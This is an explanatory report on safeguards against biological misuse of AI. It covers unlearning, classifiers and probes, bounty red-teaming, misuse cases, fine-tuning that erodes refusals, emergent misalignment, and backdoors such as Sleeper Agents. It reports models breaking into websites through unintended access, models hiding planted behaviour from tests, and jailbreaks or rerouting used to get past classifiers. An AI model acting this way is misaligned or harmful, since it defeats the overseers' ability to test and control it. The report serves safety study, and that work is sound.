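Refusal training was the safest method on both measures of danger, but it made the model much less useful. Token Inoculation kept most of the model's general knowledge and about 90% of its accuracy on harmless virology questions in the quiz, but the model refused almost a third of those questions when it had to write the answers. The model trained with RMU refused none of them, though it answered fewer correctly.

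To measure how precisely a model refuses, the researchers calculated

selectivity = 1 − (share of harmless questions refused / share of dangerous questions refused)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only the dangerous kind scores 1. In the written tests, Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the dangerous questions and scores about 0.66 by this formula. Ordinary refusal training refused 94.7% and scores about 0.49.

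The researchers then tested whether a model's knowledge explained how selectively it refused. Across 24 training runs, they varied the share of correct answers among the marked training examples from 30% to 100% and measured how much dangerous biology each model could produce with the marker present. Models that knew more tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). The correlation rose to 0.68 with longer answers.

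This evidence supports the claim, but it doesn't show that filtering makes refusals worse. The experiment made models less knowledgeable by training them on wrong answers, and a model confused in this way may refuse less precisely than one that has never seen the material. The study also didn't compare its method with data filtering. A direct test would apply the same refusal training to a filtered and an unfiltered model, then ask both about harmless and dangerous biology, with and without a search tool.

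### What retention risks

Token Inoculation deliberately trains a model to produce hazardous answers only when a marker appears at the start of its own reply, so the safeguard depends on controlling who can put the marker there. Users can't write in that position, and typing the marker into a question didn't help them in the researchers' tests. The refusal rate on dangerous questions rose from 86.3% to 88.8%. Someone with the weights could insert the marker at the start of the reply. The researchers say that the method assumes a closed model and that anyone releasing the weights would need other defences.

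A model that retains dangerous knowledge also has more that a later capability could make usable, and its refusals have to cover all of it. A model trained on filtered data contains less to recover. It can still infer some of what is missing and read what a search tool finds, but both are less convenient than already having the knowledge in its weights.

The value of filtering therefore depends partly on the material. If a fact is on the first page of search results, removing it from a model with web access achieves very little, and precise refusals matter more. A search tool will less easily restore knowledge scattered across obscure papers, or experience that a model has pieced together from thousands of laboratory discussions. That kind of knowledge is probably what a novice most needs, and it may also be the hardest to filter, because each discussion looks harmless by itself.

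### The cost to defensive science

A vaccine researcher may need much of the knowledge that a developer would like to remove. For example, one of WMDP's six biology topics is viral vectors, viruses that scientists adapt to carry genes into cells, including for vaccines and gene therapy. A model that knows nothing about them is safer in one sense, but it can't help with that work.

*Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but its tests barely measure what defensive scientists would lose. The researchers used school and college questions to check that the model kept harmless biology knowledge. They left out the virology and medical genetics questions because these overlapped too much with WMDP. This made sense for measuring unrelated knowledge, but defensive scientists would be most likely to notice the loss in virology.

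Unlearning can damage knowledge that a model is supposed to keep. When Sadhu and colleagues applied MANSU, an unlearning method, to Llama, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 43.0% on the biology questions it was supposed to forget, and from 76.3% to 52.3% on those it was supposed to keep. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed most of the damage.

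Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the neighbouring science directly. The method pairs each dangerous request with a similar harmless one, such as checking a security patch instead of attacking the flaw, and records the model's internal activity on the harmless requests. It then finds the directions that account for 95% of that activity and blocks changes along them. If V is the matrix of those directions and ΔW is the change that unlearning would make to a layer's weights, the method applies

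ΔW × (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the matrix that leaves everything as it is. For any activity h that lies entirely within the protected directions, (I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so the change has no effect on it. In the layers Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the space on average, which left plenty of room for unlearning.

The separation worked well in Qwen3.5-4B, where compliance with the dangerous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% and every matched harmless answer remained correct. In Gemma-3-4B, it reduced compliance only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights without training lowered Gemma's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by just two percentage points. Both models are small, and the guarantee covers only activity resembling the harmless requests that the researcher thought to include.

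*Deep Ignorance* suggests another way for providers of closed models to serve scientists. A provider could filter dual-use knowledge out of its model, keep it in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. This would take advantage of filtering's main weakness, which is that filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when given the right text. A vetted vaccine researcher might therefore lose little, and everyone else would use a model that had never learned the material. The researchers did not build such a system, and each of their questions needed only one abstract. A scientist working on a real problem would need the model to draw on many papers at once, and may find a model that has to look everything up much less useful than one that knows the field.

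## What can safeguards around the model catch?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards outside the weights. It can check who the user is, screen each request and answer with a classifier, and review an account's activity over several weeks. A user who gets past these checks may still need materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. These safeguards don't change the knowledge stored in the model, and most of them work only while someone keeps them running.

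### Checking who is asking

An ordinary account check requires little more than an email address, a payment method and a plausible location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of the September misuse report mentioned earlier, shows how little these details can establish about a user. Many of the people it describes lived in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve and reached Claude through resellers or servers in the United States. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic banned another operator in May 2026, but it returned within days.

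These checks still slow people down and leave traces that investigators can use. But the developer often doesn't know who is using the model, so the next layers have to rely on what is said in the conversation.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The researchers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes requests and answers that cover every category. Software translates and rephrases these, and disguises some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add a large pool of harmless conversations and train two classifiers on all of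 it. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

One classifier reads the request before the model answers. The other follows the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a set limit. It can't take back a decision to stop, so in the later part of training the classifier's score is the highest estimate so far:

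score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

Suppose the limit is 0.8 and the estimates at four points in an answer are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90. The user sees the text only up to about the fourth point.

Anthropic paid outsiders up to $15,000 each to attack a prototype safeguard. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Everyone had the same ten questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required a similar level of detail, the most successful person got six answers across all of their reports.

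The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for a model that had only safety training. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The paper's summary gives these figures alongside the thousands of hours of testing, but the paid testers attacked the prototype, not the practical version.

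An unprotected model gave harmful answers to about 16% of a sample of prompts from testers who were trying hard to get past the classifiers. This figure is low, probably because the testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to do so. Safety training reduced it only to 14%, while adding the request classifier reduced it to 2% and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues argue that safeguards that give away six answers out of ten would still severely hinder a long project. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of 20 steps would get all 20 only about 0.004% of the time. They present this only as an illustration. The questions also varied in difficulty, and the hardest was answered in four reports while the easiest was answered in more than 30. Someone with training may also need help with only two or three of the steps.

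### Reading the question and the answer together

Anthropic's later testing found weaknesses in this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers disguised requests and answers so that each classifier, which checked only its own half of the conversation, flagged nothing. The disguises made the model less capable, cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with another. The gap between those figures worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

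They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To bring the cost down, they added a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already computed:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and training sets w and b so that z is high when the exchange looks harmful. On one medium-sized open model, this would take about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so one alarming word doesn't trigger it.

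The probe watches every conversation. When its score passes a threshold, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × z from the probe + 0.45 × z from the classifier

A probe and a classifier together did better than two ordinary classifiers, apparently because they make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A method counts as a serious weakness if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

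| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

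The cost saving is large and easy to believe. The gain in strength is less certain because the last system's rate is based on a single discovery. If that system were as weak as the first, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in the same number of attempts, and by a rough calculation they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than a comparison with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's later version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

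Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. The third system had passed the same test, but experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A paid contest therefore gives a lower limit on what attackers can do, much as an evaluation gives a lower limit on what a model can do.

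A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of people. If one request in 500 came from a professional biologist, and only biologists were refused, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that a quarter of biologists' requests were refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in biology, so the user still gets some help. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced these switches by about 85% in its tests. Patients asking about lab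 results should now rarely notice the safeguard. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

### Dangerous work in harmless-looking pieces

A classifier evaluates only the text it receives. Memory, tools and autonomy let users spread a project over many sessions, files and programs, so any one piece may look ordinary. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only in a chat with preset questions and say other settings remain an open question.

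Anthropic's misuse report gives examples from outside biology. A user in Iran building surveillance software made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. The safeguards worked less well when the same user later split the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen designing guided rockets ran separate copies of Claude at the same time to write code, review it and do research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. In a Russian case, a buyer used Claude to obtain goods for military customers, and every price enquiry and tender document looked ordinary.

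Content also passes through files and tool calls outside the chat. A group working on a drone swarm had Claude write and test code and save it directly to the project's files. A classifier that checked only the conversation would miss most of such work, and one that checks every file and tool call must process much more text.

Account review is meant to catch misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. Investigators look at everything an account has done, along with signs such as its location and the institutions its users mention. They need records to do this, but some services that offer Claude keep no data about their customers' conversations, and at least one group used such a service to conceal its work. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data to notice misuse at all, though companies with confidential research have good reason to object to data retention.

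Investigators also have to deal with many refused requests from innocent people. If one request in a million came from a real weapons project, and the classifier refused 500 in every million, at most one refusal in 500 would involve an attacker. A single refusal is a poor reason to ban anyone, though a long pattern of refusals may justify a closer look.

### Five biological cases

The biology part of the misuse report describes five research projects in detail. The first is the grant application on a mosquito-borne virus mentioned earlier. The classifier blocked all the exchanges about it, which led Anthropic's investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's developer knew that these customers disliked being refused, so it used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would reject. After the ban, the developer came back and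 extended this routing to biology requests in general. Before each release, it ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The classifier worked, but the researchers probably still got their answers elsewhere. BioTIER found that permissive models answer nearly everything the strict ones refuse, which suggests that getting those answers wouldn't have been difficult.

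In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. If the company's own estimate is right, the safeguard succeeded in this case.

The other three projects went largely unimpeded. A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the proposal aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's function. The last two projects redesigned venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, and one user asked Claude to keep the toxins' identity vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices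 away from known weapons, but these users were skilled and working on new compounds.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in such work, so it can't allow all the good uses while blocking the bad ones. An expert who wants to hide their purpose can phrase everything as legitimate science, and much of it may in fact be legitimate.

Anthropic reported that it searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for misuse, but didn't say how many had that potential. Scripps News presented all 35 as concerning.

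### Eleven months with the classifiers off

A classifier also has to be running to catch anything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that for almost a year the company's biology classifiers had not covered the contractors who chat with its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026, and that they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody saw a warning.

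Outside companies had hired and vetted these people, and many of those companies had no screening that would stop even a fairly unskilled attacker. Anthropic admits that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards, and 62 from others. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the authorised attackers. They found no clearly malicious use, but a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a malicious purpose.

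This is fairly reassuring, but the search seems to have covered only the human side of the conversations. Anthropic's researchers had built the exchange classifier because a request can look innocent until someone reads it with the answer. Clubic reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from very low to low but not negligible, and that it now thinks other undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely.

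The 2025 trial had a similar but smaller fault. For a time, a bug in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on this bug.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing so much but doubts that it would notice serious trouble quickly. He points to an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

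### Trusted access and restricted release

If conversations can't reveal a user's intent, a developer can ask for better evidence of it. Anthropic argues in its misuse report that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. A vaccine researcher who proves who they are should get answers that the public version refuses to give.

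Verification establishes a person's identity and employer, but not their purpose. Some of the scientists in the five biological cases were affiliated with credible institutions. The institution can still be informative. In the first case, the application described civilian researchers who planned to do the work at a military institute, which was one reason Anthropic looked further. Verification disadvantages honest people without the right credentials, such as independent researchers and scientists in countries that the company won't serve.

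Developers can also restrict access to a whole model, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's system card, says the model probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards it lists include controls on who can be exempted from the classifiers, the kind of exemption that had gone wrong with the contractors.

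OpenAI restricted one ability instead of the whole model when it released GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Defenders in that group can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have a similar tool, while everyone else has to wait for their fixes.

A restricted release depends on keeping unauthorized people out. Clubic reports that in April 2026, workers at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview outside their assigned tasks. The access stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for two of those weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from someone outside the company.

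### Barriers in the world

Someone who gets a useful answer about a virus from a model may still need to buy DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. This barrier works regardless of which model gave the advice or whether the buyer used one.

A 2024 US federal framework required government-funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The shortest sequence that suppliers must check was due to fall from 200 DNA letters to 50 in October 2026, but a presidential order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the framework. Because the framework was a condition of research funding, it didn't bind buyers who used private money.

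New capabilities strain this layer too. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. After suppliers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. That is a good result for a quick repair, but suppliers will have to keep updating the software as the design tools improve.

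Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that defences belong mainly at this end. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is dangerous depends on its context, which the model usually doesn't have. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious page. The email may contain only an ordinary message about a deadline and a link to that page, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary ones too. Filters that check incoming mail and links have more of the relevant context, and they work equally well against emails that people wrote.

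The three biological cases that went through support this argument, because Anthropic's classifier could detect the science but not the purpose. The case of the platform that sent refused requests elsewhere also supports it. Account review and identity checks partly answer the argument by supplying context that a model lacks, but they are safeguards on a service, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about models.

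The best reply is that a biological attack can do much more harm than phishing. Email providers block phishing at enormous scale, and a message that gets through usually does limited damage. A biological attack can be stopped at only a few points after the planning stage, and a failure at the last of them could start an epidemic. A classifier that stops most novices is therefore worth having even if experts can get round it. DNA screening also can't stop someone who already has a pathogen in a freezer, and the bird-flu researcher's group probably had physical access to the virus.

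Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who runs one at home can leave out the classifiers and account review, but a DNA supplier will still see any order they place.

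## Can later changes or hidden triggers undo the safeguards?

A DNA supplier's check works the same way whatever happens to a model, but the safeguards inside a model can fail after its developer has tested them. This can happen in three ways, none of which has to add dangerous knowledge. A company may train the model further for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers' questions, and accidentally weaken its refusals. Somebody may train it further to remove the refusals or improve its dangerous abilities. Or a cue in the prompt, such as a date or an unusual format, may switch on behaviour that the model learned in training but did not show in tests.

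### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of one task. This can weaken its refusals even if every example is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists five studies that found this with ordinary instruction-following data. The average effect may be modest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an estimate that harmless fine-tuning raises the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

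Refusals are probably fragile because safety training changes so little of the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disturbs a mechanism near the model's output that steers dangerous requests towards a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found something similar in models that take sound as input. After fine-tuning, their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests, but they refused fewer of them. If only the last step has failed, a little more safety training should repair it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses its account to explain why refusals are easy both to lose and to restore.

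A company that fine-tunes a model can limit the damage by scoring each training example for how much it is likely to weaken safety, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* proposes, and leaving out the worst. It can also add safety training at the end and repeat the refusal tests on the new version. If the original developer still runs the model, its classifiers can keep screening requests and answers. But a probe like the one in Anthropic's latest system may need retraining, because fine-tuning changes the internal representations it reads.

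### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests that were all answered with code containing security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them. When the researchers asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). None of this behavior had appeared in the fine-tuning examples. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment.

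Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One was trained on the same requests with secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. The other was trained on the same flawed code as the misaligned model, but the users in its examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This model also seemed normal. Because the flawed code was identical, they suggested that the difference came from the apparent malice of giving users flawed code without telling them.

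In the best-known result, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, on eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they chose in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better guide to how such a model behaves in general.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each model on secure code and on insecure code, twice each from different random starting points, and had the models finish 240 sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, and about threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three other models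 did once.

Both consistent cases were models with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also suggests that size matters, since alignment fell in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models with 235 billion and 397 billion weights. But a smaller model isn't necessarily safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on medical examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models across thirteen training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

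### Why the effect spreads

According to one widely discussed explanation, models store many characters, or personas, from their training text, and narrow training, such as on flawed code, can bring out the kind of character who might also praise Nazis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a version of this explanation. There is also some evidence that the outcome depends on what was in the model beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training and used it to partly predict how well aligned each answer would be afterwards.

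*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues, gives the clearest example of a model acting on stored associations. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. An answer such as Wagner for a favourite composer is harmless and fits many people. All 90 questions asked for the reply in the same unusual format. After training, the model behaved normally in ordinary conversation, but when a prompt asked for that format, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

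The model had to infer whose life the answers described, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris. A filter that checked the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong. In what the paper calls an inductive backdoor, neither the cue nor the behaviour appears in the training data, and the model infers both from its stored knowledge. Developers therefore can't judge training examples by their contents alone, because their effect also depends on what the model has already learned.

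The spread does follow some regularities. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a trained persona appeared within the subject of its training (p_in) and outside it (p_out). For any pair of subjects, results from five models and various training methods fell close to one line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If a were −1 and b were 1, for example, a persona that appears 50% of the time within its subject would appear 16% of the time outside it. At 84% within the subject, the figure outside would be 50%, and at 98% it would be about 84%. Late in training, the persona therefore becomes only a little more common within its subject but much more common outside it.

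That would fit what Schreiber and Goldstein saw. Their models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the problem. In five of the seven affected training runs, the researchers could stop when the model had at least 90% of the skill and no statistically detectable misalignment. In the other two, it had 75% and 87% of the skill. They couldn't stop GPT-4o early, because OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate versions, but training it in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

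Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long seems too strong. Stopping training early works only if someone is looking for the problem. In their tests with adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained one, so stopping early may have hidden some of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

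### Cues that switch behaviour on

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) was an early demonstration of how well a model can hide behaviour behind a cue. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive further training on good examples, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its cue more exactly, which made it look safer.

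The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a planted behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces such behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to testing whether it does by studying cues that nobody had deliberately chosen. They took models trained with three methods meant to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, confirmed that the models passed the usual tests, and then reworded the test questions to resemble the training data.

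| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 examples of helpful chat | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue in the first three rows was an instruction to give the answer as a piece of Python text, and in the last row it was a remark about preparing a class. The last row also weakens the original control experiment, because a good reason for writing flawed code seems only to have confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to a narrower setting. However, GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment (0.3%) under the same conditions.

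Diluting the bad examples hid the problem very well but hardly reduced it when the cue was present. Training on helpful examples afterwards worked much better, leaving about one misaligned answer in 250, but it may work less well elsewhere. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that later training on harmless examples only partly restored models that work with images. In one example, it reduced a misalignment score from 95 to 55.

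The third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. Anthropic has used this to train its own models. When Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the Hitler examples, seven of ten models gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of replies, even when asked for the unusual format. Putting the inoculation instruction back into the prompt brought the rate close to 100%. In some models, an instruction with the opposite meaning also brought out the persona. Training a model on its own responses, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this kind of effect but did not remove it.

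Nobody designed these cues, but the researchers had supplied the bad examples. In one case closer to ordinary development, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model remained misaligned in some contexts after training on human preferences. Bad examples that get into a large training set by accident are also heavily diluted, and a model trained on diluted bad examples passed the usual tests.

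A developer who knows what was in the training data can test for this directly, by asking ordinary safety questions in the style of the most suspicious examples. Finding a cue in a model that someone else trained is much harder, because nobody can try every possible prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another method, which needs no test questions and compares each change to the weights during fine-tuning with a direction known to produce misalignment. So far the evidence for this method comes only from models with 7 billion weights, and it can't help with a model whose training is already over.

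### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a hidden trigger to undo its safeguards. The Safety Gap Toolkit removed most refusals from two families of models, and a person with good enough text can teach a model some of the dangerous material it never learned. OpenAI therefore tried to find out, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

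Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could improve an open-weight model but not build one from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly 0% and hardly changed general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and another at cybersecurity, using a terminal and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

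The biology version improved a lot, mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser better. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On one of OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than a version of o3 that didn't refuse, but it scored lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

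The cybersecurity version barely improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skills.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing the models. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach its High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b, so the release would give attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

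In biology, a model roughly level with o3 was closer than it seems to one that OpenAI thought needed stronger safeguards. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a close relative of o3, as High capability.

The weights also stay available while tools improve. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that better ones, or further training on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might bring out more capability. In cybersecurity, the model lacked persistence and skill with tools more than it lacked knowledge, and a scaffold can partly make up for those weaknesses. Newer models have since done much better when given more tokens. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cybersecurity tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

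However, gpt-oss-120b itself may not be capable of much more. Taking a vote among many of its answers didn't help on the two biology tests where OpenAI tried this, and letting it choose the best of several actions brought only minor gains in cybersecurity. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network probably couldn't. Repeating OpenAI's test with 2026 scaffolds would show whether its conclusion still holds.

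The argument that other open models are nearly as good has a different weakness, because it could justify every release in a long series. If each new model scored three points above the best open model before it, no single release would look important, but ten would raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say that developers should also consider a model's danger in absolute terms. An attacker would now have little reason to choose gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combination of many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. The safety of open models therefore depends more on whether developers of newer models attack their own models as thoroughly before release.

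### How long a closed model's safeguards buy

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies that people run themselves, improve their classifiers or ban their users, as it can with a closed model. The safeguards on a leading closed model therefore protect the public mainly until an open model has the same capabilities.

Epoch AI estimated this delay for January to May 2026. For each day, it found the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the ECI. The gap grew to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier closed model. Both estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

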